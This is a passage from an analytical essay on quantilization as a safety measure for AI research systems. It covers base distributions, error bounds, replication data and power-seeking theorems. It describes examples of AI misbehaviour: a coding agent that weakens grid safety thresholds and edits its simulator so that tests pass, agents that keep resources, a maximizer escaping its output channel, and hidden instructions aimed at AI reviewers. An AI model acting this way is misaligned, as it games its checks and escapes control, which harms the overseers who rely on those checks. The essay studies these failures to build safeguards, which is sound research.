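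The guarantee does not protect hidden gains. Suppose one of the 10,000 proposals would open a new field, worth 1,000,000 units more than its score suggests, and the reviewer ranks it 3,000th because the idea is unfamiliar. A random draw from γ gains 100 units on average from this proposal, while a 0.01-quantilizer, or any other that keeps fewer than 3,000 proposals, gains nothing from it. If the hidden gain were 100 times as large, the loss would be too, and the quantilizer would still satisfy its limit on harm. The quantilizer would pick the proposal 100 times as often as γ does if the reviewer ranked it in the top 100, but the guarantee does not make such a ranking likely.

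Whether this loss matters depends on what the system replaces. If a laboratory adds a quantilizer and its human researchers carry on as before, they are as likely as ever to make the unfamiliar proposal. If the laboratory hands over the choice of projects, that chance disappears. *When to use quantilization* sets the condition that the system should not make enormous, unforeseen benefits less frequent. This condition seems easy to meet for a system that does additional routine work, but hard for one that decides what a whole field studies.

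Taylor suggests measuring harm against doing nothing. By that baseline, a dull proposal that crowds out a great one is harmless, even though it is much worse than what the researchers would otherwise have done.

### How precise the score has to be

A maximizer needs a score that is nearly right everywhere. If U and V differ by at most ε on every possible action, the action it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) gives the same 2ε bound for a learner that repeatedly picks an option and observes how well it did. If the learner's model of the options is wrong by up to ε everywhere, this adds at most 2ε to the loss in each round, so the extra loss over n rounds grows in proportion to nε.

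A quantilizer needs only a small average error. Let ε now be the average size of the gap between U and V over actions drawn from γ. Compare the actual quantilizer, Q, with an ideal one, Q*, that has the same q but ranks actions by their true value. The difference in their expected true value is

E_Q*[V] − E_Q[V] = E_Q*[V − U] + (E_Q*[U] − E_Q[U]) + E_Q[U − V].

The middle term is zero or negative, because Q has the highest expected score of any policy with density ratios of at most 1/q. The left-hand term is at most 1/q times the average amount, under γ, by which scores are too low, and the right-hand term is at most 1/q times the average amount, also under γ, by which they are too high. These two averages add up to ε, so the quantilizer falls at most ε/q short of the ideal one.

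In the running example, if missing the flaw is the reviewer's only error, a 0.01-quantilizer falls at most 10 short. For a maximizer, ε is 1,000, which gives a useless bound of 2,000. To lower the maximizer's bound to 10, designers would have to know that the reviewer is never wrong by more than 5 on any proposal, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

The quantilizer's bound depends only on the average error, so it also tolerates enormous errors if they are rare enough to keep that average small. By contrast, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the harm from optimizing a measure depends on how heavy-tailed its error is.

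The ε/q bound includes errors from underrating work. The field-opening proposal alone adds 100 to the average error, so a 0.01-quantilizer could fall 10,000 units short of the ideal one. It does fall that far short, because an ideal quantilizer would pick the proposal one time in 100.

### How much information a maximizer's objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a lower bound on how much designers would have to specify if a maximizer's objective has to be right almost everywhere. The agent in the paper knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

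Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could rule out both tricks once they had noticed them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

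Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any performance below a threshold T that lies between two reference points. The higher one is the best result available from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designers' goals. For example, a robot running an untrained neural network would fall over, which is useless but safe. The lower one is the result of skilfully maximizing an arbitrary objective, which could rearrange the world in ways that suit nobody.

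The bound says that to reach T on average, the proxy has to carry at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the possible environments. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events, one with probability T and the other with probability B, where B is the average true reward from maximizing an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation.

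A simplified version of the proof shows where 1/p comes from. In it, all outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups, and the environment makes only one group reachable. The designers must choose the objective before anyone knows which one. The top-ranked outcome in nearly every group therefore has to be safe, and the designers must supply the information for each group separately.

With T = 0.5 and B = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is less than many training datasets contain. Marklund and colleagues expect far more for the coding agent. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. Because D grows only with the logarithm of 1/B, it reaches a terabyte only if B is around 2^(−16 trillion). Nobody has measured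 B or p for a real task.

The argument relies heavily on two independence assumptions. The first is that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes achievable. The second is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the second as a limitation and prove a version in which outcomes are divided into groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group. An agent can then generalize perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that this generalization may not help much, since similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together.

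Research doesn't fit the assumption well even in this form. The rule that fabricated data ruins a paper applies to every paper, so it covers an enormous number of otherwise unrelated outcomes. The bound therefore probably overstates how much information a research objective needs, though it's hard to say by how much. It also applies only to objectives fixed in advance. Designers who correct the objective as the work goes on can start with less information.

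A quantilizer's objective doesn't have to contain all this information, because the base distribution γ supplies some of it. The designers then need a trustworthy γ instead of a nearly complete objective.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, about an agent that does limited optimization. The agent starts from the best uninformed policies, all equally likely, and makes each one more probable the higher its proxy reward, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting distribution. A number β sets how hard it optimizes. If the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, then for any limit on the proxy's information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a β above zero for which the agent does better on average than any uninformed policy.

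This is an existence result. The proof constructs a convenient proxy equal to a small multiple s of the true reward plus independent random noise. It then shows that performance improves as β rises from zero, at a rate equal to s times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. If there are two such policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With s = 0.1, the gain is about 0.001 × β while β is small. The proof doesn't establish how far β can rise before the agent starts to do worse, or how large the gain can get.

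The proof also doesn't show that a given proxy, such as an automated reviewer, has any β that works. It assumes noise unrelated to the true value, but a reviewer that prefers fabricated results makes errors that are related to it. If the reviewer's scores fall as true value rises, even the smallest β makes the outcome worse. Taylor's cost guarantee doesn't apply either, because the agent has a KL penalty instead of a 1/q limit on its density ratios.

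## Human research outputs as a base distribution

The usual suggestion for a trustworthy base distribution γ is what human researchers do. According to *When to use quantilization*, this works only if people put everything important into either the score or their own behaviour. Researchers avoid many things that no written rule forbids, such as experiments that would wreck a shared instrument, and a distribution of their work reflects both that restraint and their mistakes.

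### What counts as one action

The cost guarantee applies to whatever unit the designers call an action, which could be a whole paper, a proposal, a code change or the next sentence.

Suppose a system writes a 25-sentence proposal and quantilizes each sentence with q = 0.1, given the sentences before it. Each sentence is at most 10 times as likely as under the human base distribution γ, so the whole proposal may be up to 10²⁵ times as likely. Even if human researchers made some disastrous proposal only once in a trillion tries, this bound would allow the system to make it every time. Quantilizing whole proposals with q = 0.1 makes each one at most 10 times as likely. The sentence-by-sentence system takes more risk, but it can find proposals that a person would almost never write, some of which might be brilliant. It also needs a reviewer who can score unfinished text, which mostly means guessing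 how the text will end.

With whole papers the factor stays at 1/q, but experts have a harder time judging whether γ is safe, because each paper depends on thousands of decisions that its readers never see. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce the results of 64 recent articles in that journal. Teams that started from the authors' final dataset fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles and failed on 9.0%. When they started from the raw data, they fully reproduced only 28.4% and failed on 37.3%. Most of the problems arose before the final analysis, in steps such as cleaning the data, excluding participants and constructing variables. Experts' approval of a paper is therefore weak evidence that the work behind it was sound. A system whose action is a whole paper also has to run the experiments,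 which could do harm before anyone reads the paper.

Code changes are easier to check than many other research outputs. Software projects keep records of many thousands of them, and tests can score a new one within minutes, though code with a security hole may pass every test. But a system that only chooses code changes will not find a new research direction.

A proposal is short enough for an expert to read in an hour, and nothing happens until someone acts on it. Proposals still seem the best compromise for a cautious designer, even though they are hard to score because nobody knows yet how the experiment will turn out.

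### Four sources of human work

The quantilizer needs a distribution over answers to the specific question, which is narrower than a distribution over research in general. A research question is often new, so it may have no past answers. Candidate base distributions differ a lot in how they handle this.

| Source | Who produces it | Samples | What selection has done | Covers a new question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
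| Published papers | Researchers whose work passed review | Up to millions | Favoured clean, positive results | Rarely |
| Unpublished drafts and proposals | The same people, plus those whose work reviewers turned down | Many, mostly in private hands | Little, apart from what authors dropped themselves | Sometimes |
| Recorded work of selected researchers | A few people with good records | Many small decisions, few whole projects | Favoured whatever the selectors value | Only near their specialities |
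| Answers written to order | A panel that the designers recruit | Tens or hundreds | Depends on who joins the panel | Yes |

Published papers are plentiful, and anyone can check them because they are public. But publication already works like a rough quantilizer. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, no paper is more than four times as likely among the accepted papers as among the submissions. A 0.01-quantilizer with accepted papers as its base can make a paper up to 400 times as likely as it was among the submissions. If human reviewers tend to miss some flaw and like the papers that have it, the flaw will be more common in γ than among submissions, and an automated reviewer trained on their decisions may score those papers too highly again.

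Drafts and proposals avoid the first round of selection and include ideas that no journal would have printed. But they are hard to get: Lee and colleagues needed the cooperation of ten scientists to collect 15 unpublished follow-ups. Nobody has checked most drafts, so designers would have to find out for themselves how much harm the drafts would do.

Using only a few excellent researchers as the base distribution makes harmful results more likely as well as good ones. The online post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a hypothetical language model that answers as an extremely capable biologist, who might invent a very beneficial technology that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. The post notes that giving people more capability creates the same problem, so it isn't specific to AI.

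A single researcher's work may also vary too little. If she gives much the same answer each time she is asked a question, scoring her answers does little to separate them. Designers could vary the circumstances, for example by listing the options in a different order or asking after she has read something unrelated. This produces plans that she could easily have made but didn't happen to think of. Plans that she considered and rejected are less suitable, because she may have had a good reason to reject them.

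A panel can answer exactly the question the designers care about. If the system only picks at random from the panel's top-ranked answers, the theorem's safety guarantee holds, but the system saves the panel no work. To save work, it has to generate new answers of the kind the panel would write, using a model trained to imitate the panel's answers.

A panel also has to produce many answers before its record is good evidence of safety. If experts check n answers and find no serious harm in any of them, they can be about 95% confident that the rate of serious harm is below 3/n. The chance that the quantilizer does serious harm is then at most 3/(nq). Keeping this at or below 1% takes at least 3,000 harmless answers for q = 0.1 and 30,000 for q = 0.01. At one working day per proposal, a panel of 50 would need about three months to write 3,000 proposals for a single question. In practice, designers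 would have to pool evidence from many questions and assume that people who answered earlier questions harmlessly will do the same with the next one. This seems reasonable for most questions, but less so for one about a new pathogen, for example.

### How much harm ordinary research does

Several projects have measured how often published findings fail to replicate. The New York Times (2026) describes two of the earlier ones. In one, researchers repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results 39% of the time. In the other, researchers repeated 50 cancer-biology experiments on animals and human cells, and fewer than half of the results held up.

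In a larger programme, SCORE, 865 researchers have since examined the social and behavioural sciences, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The programme's replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 55% of the claims held up, according to The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *Should We Trust Social Science Research?*, even though each replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of success.

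Some shrinkage was to be expected, because the study tested only positive results, and a result is more likely to come out positive when chance has inflated it. Designers who use published papers as γ would still have the same inflation in their base distribution. None of these projects covers machine learning, so they are only a rough guide to AI research.

The cost guarantee gives no protection against a fault as common as failure to replicate. At any q of 0.45 or less, a quantilizer could always choose claims that won't replicate, and a reviewer who prefers large effects would push it toward them. The damage from each false claim is usually modest, however. If each one wastes ten working days, the average loss can't exceed ten days, even if the bound is higher. Other checks, such as rerunning the analysis, do more to reduce this fault than a careful choice of q.

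Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record at the time, but that was only a few in every thousand published. Many more papers have serious errors that nobody notices or that journals don't act on. Even if only 3 in 1,000 papers deserved retraction, a 0.01-quantilizer could produce such a paper up to 30% of the time.

Hazardous results are harder to count, and a single one can matter more than thousands of false claims. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile for pest control reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed naturally resistant mice and many vaccinated ones. The obvious worry was that the same method might make a human virus deadlier.

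If one proposal in 100,000 leads to a loss of 10 million working days, it adds 100 days to the expected hidden loss under γ. If 45% of proposals each waste ten days, they add only 4.5. Experts who checked 3,000 proposals would have a 97% chance of missing the hazard, and would then conclude that human research wastes little time and is fairly safe. Designers who know that γ has such a tail can still use the version of the guarantee that limits probabilities, which ensures that a 0.01-quantilizer makes the hazardous proposal with probability at most 1 in 1,000. But they need a source other than their sample for the one-in-100,000 figure.

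The guarantee needs only a finite average hidden cost, so a commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* slightly overstates the problem in saying that it disappears if the cost has no upper limit. But without a limit on how bad a proposal can be, no sample can show that the average is small, and the post expresses doubt that useful limits exist.

### When an organization acts at once

The hidden cost of a proposal depends on what people do with it. Most research has few readers, who are free to doubt it, and reviewers, rival groups and slow funding can stop or delay a bad idea before it does harm. An organization that starts work on its system's proposal within a day bypasses nearly all of these checks, so a proposal that did no harm when a human researcher made it may do harm there.

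The theorem still holds, but E_γ[c] must now be the expected cost of human proposals in the new setting, and past data come from the old one. Suppose the designers in the running example took their expected cost of 0.1 from the historical record, and that scrutiny had prevented 95% of the harm. Without scrutiny, the same proposals would cost 2 on average, and the limit on a 0.01-quantilizer's expected cost would be 200 instead of 10.

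Scrutiny also takes a long time. SCORE began in 2019 and published its replication results in 2026, when the papers were between 8 and 17 years old. The WSJ Free Expression opinion piece *Social Science Has a Replication Problem* treats the failed replications as a sign that science can correct itself. That seems fair, but the correction came from other people's studies, and an organization that acts within a week would not benefit from them.

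Careful reading by its own staff is a poor substitute, because staff may find a false result as plausible as a true one. In an example from the same piece, Samuel Stouffer's team studied the morale of American soldiers in the Second World War and found that men from cities adjusted better to army life than men from the country. This sounds sensible because city men were used to crowds, but the opposite finding would have sounded just as sensible because country men were used to hardship.

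Organizations can make the old evidence relevant again by putting the system's proposals through the same process as human ones, with outside review and a small pilot study. This gives up much of the speed that makes automated research attractive.

### Why a uniform base gives no safety

A uniform base distribution, which makes every action equally likely, would spare designers from collecting human work, but if the actions are strings of letters, almost all of them are gibberish. Getting a readable proposal would require an astronomically small q. This would make 1/q, the factor by which expected harm can exceed that of the base distribution, astronomically large.

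A uniform base distribution is more interesting when the actions are the possible outcomes of the system's plans. Turner and Tadepalli analyse this case in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, where seeking power roughly means keeping many options open. In their simplest example, the video game Pac-Man, the player can die at once or survive and go on to eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign three different values to these outcomes, and an agent that always picks its favourite chooses survival in four of them, because two of the three outcomes require survival. A quantilizer with a uniform base has the same tendency. Whatever the scores, at least twice as many ways of assigning them to the outcomes make it lean towards survival as towards death.

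Suppose a research project can end in ten ways. In one, the system finishes and hands back its computers. In the other nine, it keeps them for some further purpose. A uniform base distribution gives keeping the computers a probability of 0.9. A 0.1-quantilizer picks the top-scoring ending, so it keeps them unless handing them back happens to score highest. The cost guarantee still holds, but its upper bound on the probability of keeping them is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which rules out nothing. If the base distribution γ instead describes human researchers who hand the computers back 99 times out of 100, the same quantilizer keeps them at most one time in ten, however highly keeping them scores.

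Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to some uneven base distributions, those in which every outcome in the larger group is at least as likely as every outcome in the smaller one. The human base in this example doesn't meet that condition, so its safety depends on how rarely people keep the computers.

How alarming the uniform case is depends on what "power" means. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that theorems of this family, which build on an earlier model by Turner and others, don't show that AI systems would cause a catastrophe. That would require showing that many systems would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, not just that power would be useful to them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also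 cares about other people and the rule of law.

This is a good objection to reading the theorem as a prediction of disaster, since surviving in Pac-Man is very different from taking over the world. But it doesn't make a uniform base any more suitable for a quantilizer. Designers need evidence that harmful actions are rare under γ, and a uniform distribution provides none. The bank example shows what a human base adds. Many people want money but few rob banks, so robbery is rare in a distribution of what people do to get money, whereas a uniform distribution over all the ways of getting it makes robbery as likely as any other.

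### Imitating people who build optimizers

MIRI argues that a quantilizer won't delegate to a maximizer if the base distribution γ makes doing so bizarre, and it applies the same argument to other drastic strategies. For example, a system meant to cure cancer is less likely to cut cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness if γ makes that strategy bizarre. The argument works well when γ is based on cancer researchers, who would never spread a fatal illness and seldom build powerful optimizers. It is a weaker argument against delegation when γ is based on machine-learning researchers, who build optimizers as part of their job.

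Suppose 30% of machine-learning proposals involve training a new agent to maximize a score. For any q of 0.3 or less, a quantilizer could propose training such an agent every time. Most of these agents are harmless, because they play a simulated game or tune the settings of another program. The dangerous proposals are those that would give a capable optimizer enough access to money, computers or people to do real damage. If one human proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, a 0.01-quantilizer makes a dangerous proposal at most 1% of the time.

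That share is probably rising. The studies by Lee and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues were human research projects in which people gave open-ended research tasks to AI agents. Those agents were not unrestrained maximizers. But giving a task to an agent is now an ordinary proposal in machine-learning research, so it wouldn't be bizarre under a base distribution drawn from current proposals.

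Selecting proposals by score may increase the risk, because a reviewer who rewards benchmark results will tend to prefer proposals for more powerful training methods. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a reason to worry about those methods. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never leaves the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, whatever its reward. A better explorer, such as GO-EXPLORE, can learn to reach many outcomes, and changing the reward changes which one it pursues. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to redirect in this way, and will therefore tend more strongly to keep their options open. If so, the best-scoring 1% of proposals would contain more dangerous optimizers than a random 1%.

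Researchers have trained optimizers for decades without a catastrophe, but this offers limited reassurance. Turner and Tadepalli, writing in 2022, attribute the lack of danger at the time to agents' inability to learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. If they are right, the harmless record from those years is little evidence that training much stronger agents would be safe.

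Designers could remove every proposal that delegates work to a capable optimizer, provided a reviewer can recognize them. This weakens the guarantee slightly, because the remaining proposals become more likely. If 30% of γ is removed, each remaining proposal becomes 1/0.7 times as likely, so a 0.01-quantilizer could make a proposal up to about 143 times as likely as under the original γ, instead of 100. The loss of usefulness is larger, since much of the best machine-learning research consists of building better optimizers. Using proposals from before AI agents became common would also make delegation rare, but those proposals don't address today's questions.

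### What no human would write

A quantilizer never takes an action with a base probability of zero, and this gives stronger protection than the cost guarantee. Thorstad quotes a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a future system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. No human researcher would submit that protocol, so a quantilizer whose γ consists of human protocols can't choose it, even if it has the highest score.

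Thorstad gives a different reason not to worry about this scenario. He argues that modern language models understand that the instruction isn't meant that way. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, and it refused on moral grounds. The answer is encouraging, but it shows only what the model writes when asked. A base probability of zero protects against this scenario without relying on the system's judgement.

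Using human research outputs as the base distribution also protects against some tricks on the reviewer. An automated reviewer may happen to rate some string of nonsense above every real proposal. A maximizer that searches all texts could find that string, but a quantilizer with a human base won't, because people don't write such strings. The protection is weaker against tricks that people do use. If one author in 1,000 hides an instruction to language-model reviewers in a proposal, a 0.01-quantilizer could do so up to 10% of the time.

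Outside extreme cases, a probability of exactly zero is hard to establish. A protocol that no human has written so far may still turn up once in a billion draws from the base distribution, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then produce it as often as once in 10 million. A model trained to imitate researchers usually gives every text some small probability, so a learned base usually lacks the strict protection that zero probability would provide.

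The same rule also keeps out good research. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that a system that simply imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under its base distribution. Lowering q helps with improbable results but not with those that γ never produces. If a discovery requires someone who knows both protein folding and an obscure branch of topology, and nobody on the panel does, no value of q will produce it. The designers can recruit such a person, but that changes γ, and the evidence that the old panel's proposals were harmless doesn't automatically carry over to the new panel.

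## How much usefulness the guarantee gives up

For a given base distribution γ and proxy score, q determines how useful a quantilizer is. A smaller q raises the average score of the system's output but weakens the guarantee, because the bound on expected harm is proportional to 1/q. The score that designers give up by keeping q large depends on how much better the best human work is than ordinary human work.

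### What a smaller q buys

If the scores of human proposals follow a normal distribution, the top fraction q scores on average φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where z is the cut-off for that fraction and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. For q = 0.01, z is 2.33 and φ(z) is 0.0267, so the average is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean.

Now suppose the scores are heavy-tailed and follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2. The share of proposals that score above x falls in proportion to 1/x², so doubling a score makes it four times rarer. The top fraction q then averages 1/√q times the mean. (The standard deviation of this distribution is infinite, so the table uses multiples of the mean.)

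| q | Cost factor, 1/q | Normal scores: standard deviations above the mean | Pareto scores: multiples of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.4 | 32 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1,000 |

With normal scores, most of the benefit comes from the first reductions in q. Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 raises the average score by 1.8 standard deviations and the cost factor to 10. Lowering it from 0.001 to 0.000001 adds only 1.6 more, while the cost factor grows a thousandfold. With Pareto scores, a hundredfold cut in q multiplies the average score by 10 no matter how small q already is.

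Because of regressional Goodhart, true value rises less than the score. If both are normal with a correlation of 0.5, a 0.001-quantilizer raises the expected score by 3.4 standard deviations but expected true value by only 1.7, while the guarantee still allows expected harm of up to 1,000 times that of the base distribution.

A poor reviewer is more useful when true value has a heavy tail. Suppose a reviewer ranks 30% of proposals correctly and ranks the others at random. The reviewer's top 1% then consists of 30% proposals from the real top 1% and 70% random ones. If value follows the Pareto distribution above, the average value of these proposals is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 times the mean. If value is normally distributed, the same reviewer's top 1% averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

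### How unequal research results are

Research results are very unequal by the usual measures. A small share of papers collects a large share of citations, and a few patents earn far more than the rest. But researchers tend to cite what others have already cited, so citation counts would be unequal even if the papers were equally good.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a narrow kind of research. Its agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small language models out of ten faults, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. A method was scored by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed on three to five public benchmarks, and it failed outright if it clearly damaged the model's general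 abilities.

For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues tested methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking in a separate audit, in which another model tries to provoke the fault in conversation and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the untrained model scored 8.7, the median method 2.5 and the top method 2.1. The median method achieved 6.2 points of the top method's 6.6-point improvement. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, the median method 5.4 and the top method 5.7. The difference between the median and top methods on deception is within the margin of error.

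If this pattern is general, a quantilizer with a large q would lose almost nothing on such tasks. Chen and colleagues leave that question open, since they audited only four methods per fault. The benchmarks may have stopped measuring anything useful near the top, or such small models may have had little room left to improve. Returns may also continue at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale and only look flat on a linear one. The methods also came from AI agents, and the results of human ideas may vary differently.

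The study supports a thin-tailed distribution of usefulness for research that improves a measured quantity, because no method can do better than a perfect score. For choosing what a whole field should study, the distribution is probably closer to Pareto, since there is no perfect score to limit it. Reviewers also find this kind of research hardest to judge, so a smaller q is most attractive where the score is least able to identify the exceptionally useful results that would justify it.

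### Choosing q

If designers know that the expected hidden cost under γ is at most k, and they ignore hidden gains, they can choose the q that maximizes the guaranteed true value, E_Q[U] − k/q. To find it, they can add actions one at a time, from the highest score down, and stop when the next action's score is below the current guarantee.

This works because the guarantee is (S − k)/q, where S is the sum of each kept action's score times its base probability. Adding an action with score u and base probability p changes it to

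(S + pu − k)/(q + p),

which is a weighted average of the old guarantee and u. So the guarantee rises if u is above it and falls if u is below it. For the four proposals with k = 0.3, the rule keeps A and B and stops at C, whose score of 5 is below the guarantee of about 5.7. This gives the same best q as before, 0.15.

Pure imitation has the best guarantee when the rule's stopping condition is never met, which happens when k is at least the average score minus the lowest score. For the four proposals this difference is 4.2 − 3 = 1.2, so when k is 1.2 or more, no quantilizer has a better guarantee than a random draw from γ.

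The shape of the scores matters a great deal here. Suppose human proposals average 50 points, and compare normal scores that have a standard deviation of 10 with the Pareto distribution:

| k, in points | Best q, normal | Guaranteed value | Best q, Pareto | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 41 | 0.16 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 59 | 0.0016 | 625 |
| 0.1 | 0.026 | 69 | 0.000016 | 6,250 |

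With normal scores, making γ ten times safer, from k = 1 to k = 0.1, adds only 10 points to the guarantee. With Pareto scores, the same change multiplies the guarantee by 10, so an organization with a heavy-tailed objective has much more reason to invest in a safe base distribution. However, a reviewer whose top mark is 100 couldn't give the scores in the Pareto columns.

Nobody knows k exactly, and underestimating it does more damage than overestimating it. In the normal case, designers who believe that k is 0.1 when it is really 1 would choose q = 0.026. Their true guarantee would be 35, which is worse than the 49 from imitation. Designers who believe that k is 1 when it is really 0.1 would choose q = 0.18 and get 64 instead of 69. So it is sensible to err toward a larger q.

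#### When q is too large, too small or beside the point

Suppose a reviewer scores 10,000 equally likely proposals. Ten exploit a weakness in the reviewer, so they score 120 but each have a hidden cost of 1,000. Another 190 are excellent and score 100, and the remaining 9,800 are mediocre and score 10. Only the first ten have a hidden cost. With a second reviewer, the scores are the same, but the 190 proposals that score 100 also have a hidden cost of 180 each.

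| q | Average score | True value, first reviewer | True value, second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 120 | −880 | −880 |
| 0.01 | 102 | 2 | −160 |
| 0.02 | 101 | 51 | −120 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 18 | −16 |
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 7 |

With the first reviewer, the best value of q is 0.02, which keeps every excellent proposal and dilutes the harmful ones as much as possible without adding mediocre ones. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps 1,000 proposals, 800 of them mediocre. At q = 0.001, it keeps only the ten harmful ones.

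With the second reviewer, no quantilizer is worth using. The only way to score highly is to do something harmful, so each reduction in q from 1 makes the result worse until only harmful proposals are left. Designers then need a different score. They can't tell the two reviewers apart from the scores alone, so they need evidence about true value, such as expert grades on a sample of the high-scoring proposals.

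A variant of the method keeps every action that scores within some percentage of the best possible score. It is less likely to keep mediocre proposals, since the cut-off rises with the top score, but more likely to keep only harmful ones. With a margin of 10% of the top score, it would keep proposals that score 108 or more, which are exactly the ten harmful ones.

Capping the score helps when q is too small. If every proposal worth 90 points or more counts as 90, and 2% of human proposals reach the cap, a quantilizer that splits ties in proportion to base probabilities acts like the satisficer described earlier. It makes no proposal more than 50 times as likely as it is among human proposals, even if q is 0.001. A cap suits tasks that people already know how to do safely and well enough, such as reproducing a published experiment.

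#### The temptation to lower q

According to *Embedded Agency*, performance seems to improve as designers lower q, while the risk grows until a possibly sudden failure. In the running example, where the flawed proposal ranks first, each tenfold cut in q makes the quantilizer ten times as likely to pick it, from 0.1% at q = 0.1 to certainty at q = 0.0001. A team that starts at 0.1 and cuts q tenfold after every ten runs without an accident has about a 31% chance of getting through the first 30 runs safely. If it does, each cut will have looked justified because the scores rose and nothing went wrong, but the next run is certain to pick the flawed proposal.

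Fixing q in advance from an estimate of k is a partial defence, because to lower q later the team would have to argue that γ is safer than it had thought. Good results from a few runs are weak evidence that γ is safer.

### Selection measured in bits

Some critics argue that quantilization adds nothing because a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ is equivalent to a maximizer limited to n bits of output. Ten bits can encode 1,024 messages, so by this argument a 0.001-quantilizer is about as capable as a maximizer with 10 bits of output, and a one-in-a-million quantilizer is about as capable as one with 20 bits. The critics also point out that MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and was not satisfied with that approach.

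The argument has two halves, and both allow a small constant number of extra bits, c.

1. *The quantilizer does at least as well as the maximizer.* Take the best strategy that n bits can describe. Suppose that a random draw from γ produces it with probability at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾. Then that strategy, together with everything that scores at least as high, makes up at least that fraction of γ. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ therefore never picks anything worse.
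2. *The maximizer does at least as well as the quantilizer.* Use a pseudo-random generator to produce a fixed list of strategies drawn from γ. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so one of these almost certainly turns up within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. Giving its position in the list takes about n bits, plus a constant number for the instruction to look it up.

The first half depends on how γ encodes strategies. It requires a distribution in which anything that n bits can describe turns up about once in 2ⁿ draws. A random string of computer code can have this property if the machine ignores everything after the first complete program. A quantilizer then needs a very small q to do anything useful, as it does with a uniform base, and at that q it can also find short programs that do something terrible, such as starting an unrestrained optimizer.

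A base distribution of human work doesn't have this property. A harmful program may take only 200 bits to write down, but that doesn't mean human researchers propose it once in 2²⁰⁰ tries. They may propose it far less often, or more often if someone has published it. The second half of the argument still holds, and it is reassuring here because the maximizer can only pick a number from 1 to about 1,000, which selects one of 1,000 proposals that people wrote.

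Suppose people steer a robot with a joystick to make coffee and succeed half the time. If the score recognizes success, a 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts always makes coffee, using only two bits of selection. Over random motor commands, the same quantilizer would mostly make the robot twitch on the floor. The equivalence is therefore useful for measuring selection, but we can infer little about safety from it until we specify the base distribution γ.

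It also concerns only the system's output. A real maximizer with a 10-bit output channel might look for another way to affect the world, for instance by exploiting the hardware it runs on. A quantilizer, as defined, has no reason to look for one, but engineers would need more than the definition to build a quantilizer.

### Is the price too high?

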